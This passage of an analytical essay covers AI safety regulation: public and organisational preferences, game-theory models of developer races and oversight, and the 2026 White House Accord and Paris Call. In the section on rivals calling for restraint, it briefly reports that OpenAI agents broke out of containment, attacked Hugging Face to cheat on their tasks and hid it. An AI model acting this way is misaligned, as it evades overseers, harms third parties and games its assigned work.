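| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4† |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0† | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0† | 1.6† | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3† | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than anyone else that AI needs regulation, averaging 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet they were almost indifferent between safety and innovation. They cared much more about who would make the rules, and their two favourite packages had the government regulating AI nationally. The one favouring safety would win about 58% of the time and the one favouring innovation about 57%. A person who wants AI regulated may therefore not want more spent on safety.

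Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about the growth that technology could bring. Chinese respondents were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. Some may have been reluctant to tell a pollster that they would rather trust companies than their government.

American respondents clearly preferred safety, but Lundgren and Tallberg consider US policy the closest match to the least popular package. Their description fits US policy in 2025 better than in 2026.

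People who saw AI as risky, or expected it to affect them badly, gave more weight to safety, which fits the argument from interests. Left-right politics made little difference. Safety's advantage was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, the people who run companies, ministries and large charities may care less about safety than the public does.

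The experiment did not measure how much the public would pay for safety, because no proposal came with a price, a tax or a delay. A fourth attribute for cost could have measured this. If adding $5 to a monthly bill lowered a proposal's chance of winning by 12.5 points, safety would be worth about $5 a month to the average respondent. Even then, people might answer differently if they actually had to pay.

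### What organisations told the European Commission

Public consultations show what organisations ask for when a real law is at stake. Tallberg and colleagues examined responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation, held before it proposed the EU's AI law. Of the 1,216 responses, they kept 505 from identifiable organisations with a base in the EU. About 40% came from companies and business associations.

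On the questionnaire, respondents scored six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). They used the same scale for six possible legal requirements, including human oversight and clear liability rules. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of scores, so they did not have to interpret written answers. The table gives the average scores their statistical model predicts for each group.

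| Group | Concern about AI | Importance of legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted looser rules, but they still considered legal requirements important. The scale may understate the gap between businesses and campaign groups, because many campaign groups scored near the top and could not go much higher.

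The written comments differ more sharply. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European branch said strict liability for AI "would have a chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, a Brussels migrants' rights group, wanted a trusted outsider to check whether companies complied, because it did not accept self-regulation.

The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The predicted business score for legal requirements falls from 4.4 where the sector is weakest to 4.1 where it is strongest, as one would expect if companies resist rules more when they have more to lose. However, only about a quarter of the businesses were technology companies, and their scores for legal requirements did not differ reliably from those of other businesses. The results are therefore mostly about companies that may buy AI, some of which would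 gain from rules that make their suppliers more careful.

Organisations chose whether to take part, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. They rated how important each requirement was without being told what it would cost. Two organisations could both give human oversight a 5 when one meant a full-time reviewer and the other a monthly spot check.

### Comments on the US AI Action Plan

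In February 2025 the White House asked for views on its planned AI Action Plan and received 10,068 comments. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to put each commenter into one of three groups (Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society) and assign each comment up to two of six "worldviews". "Accelerationists", for example, want speed and little regulation, while supporters of "public interest AI" focus on rights and fair outcomes. The researchers also read 45 submissions closely, including 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks.

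The technology companies mostly asked for American leadership, investment in infrastructure and light regulation, and many wanted federal rules to override state laws. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. IBM and Microsoft emphasized trust more, but IBM preferred voluntary assessments to compulsory outside audits. Anthropic, unlike most, called for mandatory tests if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. Advocacy groups wanted enforceable audits and remedies for people harmed by AI, and were more willing to let states write their own rules.

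This contrast rests mainly on the 45 submissions. In the full set, the researchers kept 9,583 comments, of which only 16 are from Big Tech and 9,318 are from "civil society," a category that includes individuals, governments, trade associations and companies outside the technology industry. Johnson & Johnson, which asked for voluntary standards, is in the same category as civil rights groups that want legally binding ones.

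The coding is also uncertain. In an early check, about 85% of the worldview labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo matched Gemini's, but two models can make the same mistake. Gemini also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI a "huckster scam". That comment offers no policy, but it shows how its writer feels about AI. Another 463 comments stayed in the data with only one label, and most of these condemned AI, often as theft of creative work.

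The comments are not a representative snapshot of American opinion, although Carvão and colleagues call them one. People who write to the government about AI are likely to feel more strongly about it than people who do not.

### Businesses cite less evidence

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, compared how much evidence commenters offer. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from 10 US federal agencies. They dropped comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They sorted the commenters into six types and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the citations. In a test against citations marked by hand, about 80% of the citations the model found were correct, and it missed 10% to 19% of the real ones.

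Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of typical length. In comments of the same length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many, universities 2.4 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Civil society groups cited more than three times as many research articles as businesses, and about twice as many legal and government sources.

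Tran and colleagues conclude that civil society groups are acting as "honest brokers", who bring in varied evidence and so leave policymakers with more options. The citation counts do not establish this, because a campaign group can cite 30 papers that all support its own proposal, and the researchers did not record what each comment asked for or how it used its sources. Some groups also rely heavily on their own organisation's work. 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups, compared with 10 businesses.

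The low number of citations from businesses does not show that they know less, because they may have useful data that they do not want to publish, or less need to persuade regulators in writing. Tran and colleagues note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Small charities that cannot get meetings with officials have to rely on written arguments.

### Which harms should come first

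Rights groups and catastrophic-risk groups want safety money spent on different things. Carvão and colleagues found that the advocacy groups they examined in detail focused largely on harms to people's rights. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights blamed AI for wrongful arrests, denied loans and worse healthcare, and asked for bias audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted public consultation before government agencies adopt AI tools. Neither measure would show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

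Suppose one kind of AI error does 10 units of harm every year, while a catastrophe would do 100,000 units and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Both have an expected harm of 10 units a year. Researchers can count the victims of the error, but nobody can measure the probability of the catastrophe. The catastrophe deserves ten times as much attention as the error if its true chance is 1 in 1,000, and a tenth as much if it is 1 in 100,000. Two groups with the same values could therefore want very different budgets because they estimate that chance differently.

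They may also disagree about whom to trust. Anthropic, which Carvão and colleagues class as a "safety advocate", wanted intelligence agencies to help test powerful models and proposed export restrictions on some model weights. The advocacy groups objected to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security. A group that campaigns against surveillance could see a larger role for intelligence agencies as a danger.

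In the seven-country experiment, the advantage of safety over innovation was similar for policing (11.8 points), the workplace (12.1) and warfare (13.7). No question covered engineered diseases or loss of control over AI. The experiment therefore does not settle which harms the public would put first.

### What organisations gain or risk by their positions

Civil society organisations need money, members and access to decision-makers, and their public positions can affect all three. Carvão and colleagues list limited funding among the problems public-interest groups face. None of the three studies of submissions compared groups' positions with their sources of income, so claims about how funding affects what groups say rest largely on reasoning about incentives.

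Groups have a reason to emphasise the harms that worry their donors, such as catastrophe or, for civil rights donors, discrimination. The incentive is more complicated for groups funded by the donors Chen described, whose wealth is in AI companies. Warning about AI may help a group win a grant from them, but if the group then won a law that hurt those companies, the donors could have less to give.

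Members can push a group in a different direction. Tallberg and colleagues observe that AI gives campaign groups a chance to mobilise public concern, and that unions deeply fear automation. Strong demands may attract members, who may then see a compromise as a betrayal. But a group that will not compromise can lose influence over the final law, especially if officials prefer to work with a more flexible one.

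Some organisations also need access to companies. The evaluator METR, for example, cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. A harsh report might make the next developer less willing to do so, but a soft one would damage the reputation that makes METR's approval worth having. A law that guaranteed access for evaluators would ease this conflict. It would also benefit evaluators, so their support for it is partly self-interested even if the law is a good idea.

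Universities have ties to companies too. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that compares AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, partly because they fund academic research and sponsor academic events. Readers therefore have reason to check who paid for a study, though company funding does not make a study wrong.

Donors may fund groups that already agree with them, so a funding tie does not show that a group's view is insincere. Suppose five groups favour compulsory safety tests and five oppose them, and a donor who favours tests funds the first five. The groups' views would then match their funding exactly, though none of them had changed its position. A group that changed its position after receiving a grant, or that criticised every company except its funder, would be better evidence of influence. A group that campaigns for a rule its funder opposes gives some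 evidence of independence.

Money can still change the debate when everyone is sincere. If each of the ten groups used to file one comment a year, and funding now lets the five that support testing file ten each, supporters will send 50 of the 55 comments. An official who counted the comments would see 91% support, although the groups are still evenly divided.

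## When the three groups' preferences converge

Companies, governments and civil society can all want safer AI and still fail to agree on a law. They may share a goal, such as keeping dangerous models off the market, but disagree about the rule, for example whether outsiders should test every model for six weeks before release. Even if they agree on the rule, they may disagree about who pays for the tests, who checks that they were done, and what happens to a company that skips them.

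These disagreements affect one another. In the earlier example, a company refused to spend 20 on safety to save itself 10, although its country's residents would have gained 60. If taxpayers pay 12 of the cost, the company pays 8 to save itself 10. It then has a reason to support a rule that requires the spending and to obey it without enforcement, and the government still comes out 48 ahead. A campaign group might accept the rule but object to taxpayers sharing the cost, because it thinks a rich company should pay to make its own products safe.

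### Three zones in a race

Whether competitors even share the goal depends on how dangerous carelessness is for them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers that either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Ignoring them makes a developer s times as fast, but exposes it to a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. The probability of this setback is p for a developer that ignores precautions throughout the race, and half of p for one that ignores them half the time. The setback harms only the unsafe developer, not its rival or the public.

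When the end of the race is near, the prize for winning matters far more than income along the way. Developers in the model tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more, which produces three zones.

| Zone | Risk of a setback | Range when s = 1.5 | Best for developers as a group | What developers end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | p above 1 − 1/(3s) | above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |
| Dilemma | p between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
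| Innovation | p below 1 − 1/s | below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The limits follow from the payoffs. Suppose s is 1.5 and the prize is worth 100 at the safe pace. The model measures income per unit of time, so the prize is worth 150 to an unsafe developer, which arrives in two thirds of the time. Developers that arrive together split the prize, so two safe developers get 50 each and two unsafe ones get 75 × (1 − p) each. If only one is unsafe, it gets 150 × (1 − p) and the safe one gets nothing.

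Developers as a group do better with safety when 50 is more than 75 × (1 − p), or when p is above 0.33. But developers copy, roughly, whichever behaviour earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Against that mix, a safe developer averages 25 and an unsafe one averages 112.5 × (1 − p), so safety spreads only when p is above 0.78.

In the dilemma zone, every developer would gain from a rule that bound them all. How much enforcement the rule needs depends on p. At p = 0.7, a developer with a safe rival earns 45 by being unsafe and 50 by staying safe, so it may keep to the rule if it trusts its rival to do the same. At p = 0.6, being unsafe earns it 60, so it would gain by cheating, and the rule needs penalties.

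Han and colleagues see little case for regulation outside the dilemma zone. They argue that a safety rule would change nothing in the compliance zone and could hold back useful progress in the innovation zone. But they measure social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. Assuming that competitors share the damage from one another's setbacks doesn't change the zones' limits, and it still doesn't count harm to the public.

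Suppose each setback also did 100 units of harm to outsiders. At p = 0.2, two unsafe developers get 60 each, 10 more than they would get by being safe, but each also causes 20 in expected harm to outsiders. If that harm is included, being unsafe is better overall only when p is below about 0.14. Between 0.14 and 0.33, developers would jointly oppose a safety rule that civil society had good reason to want.

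When the end of the race is far away, income from ordinary products matters more than the prize, and developers tend to act safely without a rule requiring it. They can be more careful than is best for them as a group, and Han and colleagues then recommend encouraging risk-taking. That advice does not account for harm to the public.

Developers could enforce safety among themselves, though the safe ones would bear the burden. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, which also slows them down. If the punishment brings both to a halt, safe behaviour spreads through the whole dilemma zone, because an unsafe developer earns nothing against a rival that punishes it. Punishment can also hold back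 useful development. Rewards, such as sharing knowledge or staff with other safe developers, avoid that problem in several scenarios.

### When trust, compliance and oversight support one another

Enforcing safety rules costs governments money too, and a regulator may not do it if nobody notices the difference. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues study this problem in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), using a game from earlier work by Alalawi and colleagues with a user, a developer and a regulator. The user decides whether to adopt an AI product. The developer decides whether to follow the safety rules, which costs it 0.5. The regulator decides whether to enforce them, which costs it 0.5 when oversight is cheap and 5 when it is expensive.

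If the user adopts a safe product, the user, the developer and the regulator each gain 4 before costs. The regulator's gain represents taxes on AI sales, or the bigger budget it may get as AI spreads. An unsafe product costs the user 0.4 in the riskier version of the game. A regulator that enforces the rules takes 1.5 from an unsafe developer and spends 0.5 on doing so. The table lists the payoffs of the user, the developer and the regulator, in that order, when oversight is cheap.

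| Developer and regulator | User always trusts | User trusts only if the regulator enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies, regulator enforces | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Developer complies, regulator does not enforce | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Developer does not comply, regulator enforces | −0.4, 2.5, 3 | −0.4, 2.5, 3 |
| Developer does not comply, regulator does not enforce | −0.4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

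If the user always trusts, the regulator saves 0.5 by not enforcing the rules, the developer then saves 0.5 by ignoring them, and the user ends up with a harmful product.

With conditional trust, a regulator that stops enforcing the rules now loses 3.5, because the user stops buying. If the regulator enforces the rules, a developer that ignores them saves 0.5 but loses 1.5. The user gains 4 by trusting. Each of them therefore does best by cooperating as long as the other two do. But mutual distrust is also stable, because nobody gains by changing alone when the user refuses AI, the developer ignores the rules and the regulator does not enforce them.

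When oversight costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing the rules even if everything goes well, so conditional trust is not enough. A grant of more than 1, paid only if the regulator enforces the rules, would cover this loss. The game's bonus for catching unsafe developers would not, because the regulator has nobody to catch when all developers comply. Agreement on the rule therefore depends on someone agreeing to pay for oversight.

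Distrust works as a punishment in this game because the user is also the victim. It would work less well against a model that helps criminals attack other people.

### Reporters and expert commentators

Users can make their trust conditional only if they know what regulators and developers are doing. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators who advise users. A commentator can pay to investigate, which guarantees correct advice, or save the money and guess. Investigating is worthwhile when:

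chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating

If guesses are wrong half the time, and a commentator's reputation gains 1 from good advice and loses 1 from bad, an investigation is worthwhile if it costs less than 1. If it costs 5, the gain and loss must add up to more than 10 for it to be worthwhile.

Cooperation also depends on whether commentators investigate regulators or developers. If they investigate regulators, all four groups can cooperate stably, provided that investigating is worthwhile, the fine is larger than the developer's cost of compliance, and the regulator earns more from AI sales than it spends on enforcement. If they investigate developers, users avoid unsafe products and developers comply, but regulators stop enforcing the rules because the reports already make developers comply. Good reporting on developers can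 therefore reduce a government's willingness to pay for oversight.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, leave the regulator out altogether. Their reports are correct with probability q. When users follow the reports, a safe developer makes a sale with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, so safety pays when:

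(2q − 1) × value of a sale > cost of safety

If a sale is worth 4, the reports have to be right more than 62.5% of the time when safety costs 1, and more than 87.5% of the time when it costs 3. In simulations, cooperation collapsed when the reports were too unreliable, or when safety or the reports cost too much.

Users can also free-ride on those who pay for reports. If every product is safe, a user who trusts the products does better than one who pays. Once enough users stop paying, unsafe products become profitable again.

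News reporting has changed company behaviour. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite an investigation by the news site Vox into contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, which OpenAI removed afterwards. This is only one success, and the practice was easy to prove from documents and easy to stop.

### Language models in the roles

Both Buscemi's and Balabanova's teams also had language models play the roles. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, with the same model in every role of a given game. In single-round versions of the three-role game, conditional trust made the GPT-4o players more trusting and cooperative, but when Mistral Large played, the users refused AI and the developers and regulators stopped cooperating.

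Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so. Cooperation among the players simulated by Mistral fell at first and then recovered. When Buscemi and colleagues gave one player a personality, such as a strict regulator or an aggressive developer, distrust and non-compliance were the most common result with both models.

In the game with commentators, the models playing that role investigated when the gain to their reputation was large enough, much as the theory predicts. Regulators mostly did not enforce the rules. Balabanova and colleagues found that developers cooperated more when commentators investigated them than when commentators investigated regulators.

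GPT-4o and Mistral faced the same payoffs, so their opposite reactions must come from differences between the models. The results are therefore weak evidence about real companies or regulators, but better evidence that a government should be careful about asking a language model to predict how people will respond to a rule.

### When two companies can keep a slower pace

Two companies may be able to slow down together without a regulator. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge. In one of their examples, safety knowledge advances at half the companies' top speed. A company's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's.

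If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, each one's profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so racing is better for both as long as the rate of disaster is below 0.5. A leading company that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, 0.5 × 2 = 1, because its rival keeps advancing and taking business from it, so it gains by slowing alone only if the rate of disaster is above 1.

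Between those limits, both companies would like to slow down together, but neither would slow down if its rival kept racing. In the example, where the disaster rate is 0.9, each company earns 0.40 times its starting profit if both keep pace with safety and 0.345 times if both race, so mutual restraint earns 16% more. A leader that waits for a rival that keeps racing earns only 0.340 times its starting profit.

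Much of the burden of an agreement falls on the leading company, which has to wait for its rival to catch up before both advance at the pace of safety knowledge. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the wait is so long and dangerous that the leader prefers to keep racing, so a deal is easier to reach early. A deal that froze each company's position would shift the burden to the follower, which may be one reason rivals distrust a slowdown proposed by the leader.

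Each company can hold the other to the deal by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. This threat deters less when companies can hide new capabilities until release. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with a constant disaster rate of 0.9, a company earns 0.40 by keeping the deal and 0.345 by cheating if its rival notices at once. The longer the rival takes to notice, the closer the cheater's earnings get to 0.417, so with a long enough delay it earns more by cheating.

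Companies can sustain restraint despite any delay if the disaster rate is above 1, but no amount of openness will sustain it if the rate is below 0.5. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators access to unreleased models can therefore be decisive only when the rate is between 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would sustain restraint more easily if they counted society's losses as well as their own.

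### The rivals' calls for restraint

In September 2026, within a day of Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, leaders at rival companies OpenAI, Google and xAI publicly backed the idea, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Connor Martin, a fellow there, points to two recent causes for alarm. OpenAI had lost control of AI agents that broke out of a contained environment, attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. Anthropic had reported that some users tried to use Claude for research that could help them build biological weapons.

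If these events raised the companies' own estimates of the risk, the timing fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a higher risk can move companies from a range where they only race to one where they would slow down together. Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, although wanting that assurance fits an assurance game just as well.

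The leaders had not agreed on a common pace, how to share the cost or who would enforce a limit. Investors may already have borne some of that cost, since AI shares fell that week and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing. The 1,386 company employees who signed the July statement had been more specific about the government's role, saying they wanted the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

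Fudenberg and Koh cite both Cory Doctorow, a critic of the technology industry, and Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, among those who have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. That risk depends on the rule, since a licence that only large companies can afford would keep out newcomers, while a limit on only the most advanced models would mostly restrict the leaders.

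### The White House Accord

Later that month, several of the same companies reached an agreement with the US government that did not cover speed. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord's name does not refer specifically to AI far beyond human ability.

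Gan lists the four layers of checks that each company promised:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The three groups agree, at least in outline, on a rule whose direct cost falls mostly on the companies. An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep the client.

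There is almost no agreement on enforcement. The Accord sets no penalties, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering this.

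The White House announced the first deadlines two months later. On December 3 it said the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Reuters lists SpaceX in place of xAI, and Elon Musk leads both. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors may start without agreed standards to audit against. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, though missing them carries no penalty.

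Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the White House that the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended. But the Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. In the game-theory model of users, developers and regulators, trust keeps developers careful only if users can tell whether oversight is working. An unpublished audit may still help a board find problems, but it gives users little evidence of whether oversight is working.

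Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company would gain just as much from moving faster. Even if the audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 10% of compute, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall only from 75% to 67.5%. If the four layers became law, the audits would be compulsory, but each company could still choose its speed.

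This argument is persuasive about the incentive to race, but it may understate the audits' effect. Gan treats them only as more safety research or more productive safety research. In practice, a bad audit report could lead a board committee to hold back a model, and if several boards applied similar standards, their decisions would act somewhat like a common rule. However, none of the four layers requires a board to do this.

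The companies would also face a legal obstacle if they tried to limit the speed of research themselves. Gan notes that even their promised regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Governments restrict agreements between competitors because such agreements can raise prices or keep out newcomers. A joint limit on research would therefore probably need official approval, which would require the support of an administration that has rejected a slowdown.

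### The Paris Call

A second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, brought in other governments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

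The alerts could be valuable, because a company that learns how a rival's model escaped its controls can check its own. But the company that sends an alert faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its competitors benefit from the warning without these risks. Each signer therefore has a reason to want prompt alerts from the others but delay its own. A protected channel, in which reports could not be used as evidence in court, would reduce the legal risk of reporting. It could also make it harder for victims to win compensation, so civil society groups might reasonably disagree about it.

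The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign it, so it gives neither country any assurance about the other. Google and Meta did not sign it either, but both had signed the White House Accord, so they do not object to outside audits in principle. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets signers disagree about when a test is needed, and a company that rarely finds one appropriate could still say it had kept its promise.

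## Why a stated preference may differ from a real one

When a company signs a voluntary agreement such as the Paris Call, this shows only that it preferred signing to refusing. It may want what the agreement promises, or it may hope to avoid something worse, such as a binding law. Political scientists faced the same problem when they tried to determine whether American businesses had wanted their country's welfare laws.

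Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, call this the "problem of preferences". People in politics often ask for the best result they think they can get instead of the one they want, because they anticipate how others will react. An industry that wanted no law at all can seem to have won when legislators choose the milder of two strict laws, even though it had already lost when the choice narrowed to those two.

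Silence can also mislead. Before the 1930s, state legislators held back many social programmes without being lobbied, because they feared losing employers to other states. An employer that said nothing about a bill may have disliked it but expected it to fail anyway.

### Strategic and sincere support

The papers of two business groups, the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce, contain an unusually clear case of strategic support, which means backing a measure without wanting it for its own sake. *The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman, 2012) documents that both groups opposed Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, in any form. In September 1964 the manufacturers' association told its field staff to get as many businesses as possible to write to Congress against it.

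Two months later the Democrats won a landslide election. The association now counted only two members of the key House committee as dependable opponents of Medicare. It still told its own members to fight Medicare, but it also urged them to back a voluntary insurance plan from John Byrnes, a Republican ally. In February 1965 one of its staff wrote to Byrnes that industry could strongly support his plan.

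The political scientist Peter Swenson read that letter as a sign that business interests had changed. Broockman points out that all five advantages it listed were over the government's bill, not over having no programme. When the association polled its members that January, they almost unanimously opposed Medicare in any form.

The strategic support still had a large effect. Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman, unexpectedly added Byrnes's plan and a proposal from the American Medical Association to the government's bill. The association had spent more than $900,000 advertising the bill's shortcomings, and it ended up with a much bigger programme than the one it had opposed. Campaigners can therefore gain from a company's support even when it is insincere.

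Other business support has been sincere. Hacker and Pierson report that in 1910 the manufacturers' association surveyed 25,000 employers about automatic compensation for injured workers, and 95% favoured it, largely because lawsuits over injuries were expensive and unpredictable. Swenson argues that large employers that already paid for pensions also gained when the state took over that expense, because their smaller rivals had not been paying it. An AI company that already runs expensive safety tests could sincerely want a law that makes its competitors run them too.

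Events just before a company changes its position can be a clue to its motive. A threat of regulation changes what the company can get, while a new technology, or a law it has already adapted to, can change what it wants. American electricity companies have changed their positions for both kinds of reason. Around 2009, Duke Energy got nearly 70% of its power from coal and American Electric Power got 84%, yet both backed a federal cap on carbon emissions once some regulation looked almost certain, while insisting on free emission permits.

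Exelon, which got more than 90% of its power from nuclear plants, expected the same cap to earn it the equivalent of 36% of its operating income. It left the US Chamber of Commerce in protest at the Chamber's opposition. Dominion later came to support federal limits on power plants, as coal fell from 47.5% of its generation in 2006 to 15% in 2017.

### How a threat changes a position

Suppose a company values having no AI rule at 10, a light federal rule at 7 and strict state rules at 2. If the light rule fails, strict rules pass with probability p. Resisting the light rule is then worth:

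10 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 10 − 8p

The light rule is worth 7 to the company, so the company supports it when p is above 0.375. At p = 0.2, resisting is worth 8.4, so the company opposes the rule. At p = 0.6, resisting is worth 5.2, so the company supports it. In both cases, the company ranks the three outcomes in the same order and would rather have no rule.

The threshold is the same for a company with little influence. If its lobbying makes the light rule only slightly more likely, it still trades a small chance of 10 − 8p for a small chance of 7. Lobbying that costs money raises the threshold.

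A second company values the light rule at 11, perhaps because its competitors would have to follow it too. It supports the rule whatever p is. At p = 0.6, both companies could truthfully say they want the rule to pass. They would disagree only when strict rules seemed unlikely.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, described a similar choice in the United States between a "transparency-only federal floor" and state regimes with audits, liability and even criminal penalties, according to Reason. A company that supports federal transparency rules may not want them for their own sake.

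Broockman lists other reasons to overstate support. Political action committees, which raise money for candidates, give more to whichever party controls Congress, because access to the majority is worth more. An AI company might likewise endorse a bill to gain a role in writing it. People also accept a measure now to prevent a bigger one later. Mills, for example, may have enlarged Medicare partly to weaken demand for universal public insurance.

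### Promises that cost nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, do not bind the sender and cannot be checked. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still carry information, but less of it as the interests of speaker and listener diverge.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the government thinks every level is equally likely. The government wants the strictness of its rules to equal the danger, but the company wants the rules 10 points looser. If the government believed whatever number the company gave, the company would subtract 10, so the government can't trust an exact number.

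A company that wants looser rules than the government does can still be believed if its message is vague. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, the government wants rules as strict as the danger, and the company wants them 10 points looser. The company says "high" when the danger is above 70 and "low" when it is below, and the government sets the rules at the middle of that range, 85 or 35. At a danger of exactly 70, the company wants rules of 60, which is halfway between the two. It therefore prefers 85 when the danger is above 70 and 35 when it is below, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted rules at least 25 points looser, the government could learn nothing from its messages.

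Robert Aumann made a more pessimistic argument in 1990, that a promise conveys no information if a company would make it whatever it planned to do. This applies to the earlier race between two companies when each would lose 300 in a catastrophe and so does best by matching its rival. A company that plans to be careful gets 32.5 if its rival is careful too and −28 if its rival races. A company that plans to race gets 23 if its rival is careful and −20 if its rival also races. Both kinds of company want a careful rival, so both would promise restraint to encourage it.

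The promise may still help if the rival believes it, because the company then earns 32.5 by keeping its word and only 23 by breaking it. Talk can therefore help two companies that already partly trust each other to both choose to be careful. When the loss from a catastrophe is only 100, the company earns more by breaking its promise (53) than by keeping it (42.5), even if the rival believes it.

### Asking for rules while racing

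By July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all publicly supported regulating the most advanced AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that each had published a detailed statement of his views in the previous five weeks, and called them the three men racing hardest to build superhuman AI.

A company that races while calling for regulation is not necessarily hypocritical. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of the researchers behind the model of crowded AI races, said that companies may support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety" (UChicago Harris, 2026). In the two-company game with a loss of 100, each company does best by racing, but both would be better off under a common rule that made them careful. A purely selfish company would therefore race while campaigning for the rule.

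The same reasoning is an answer to part of the criticism of *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that AI company employees signed in July. The most common complaint, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, was that the employees were asking the government to do something they could do themselves. A company that slowed down alone in the game would get 2 instead of 20, so it can refuse to go first and still want a rule. The complaint has more force against a company that has not taken steps it could take alone with little disadvantage, such as giving outside evaluators better access.

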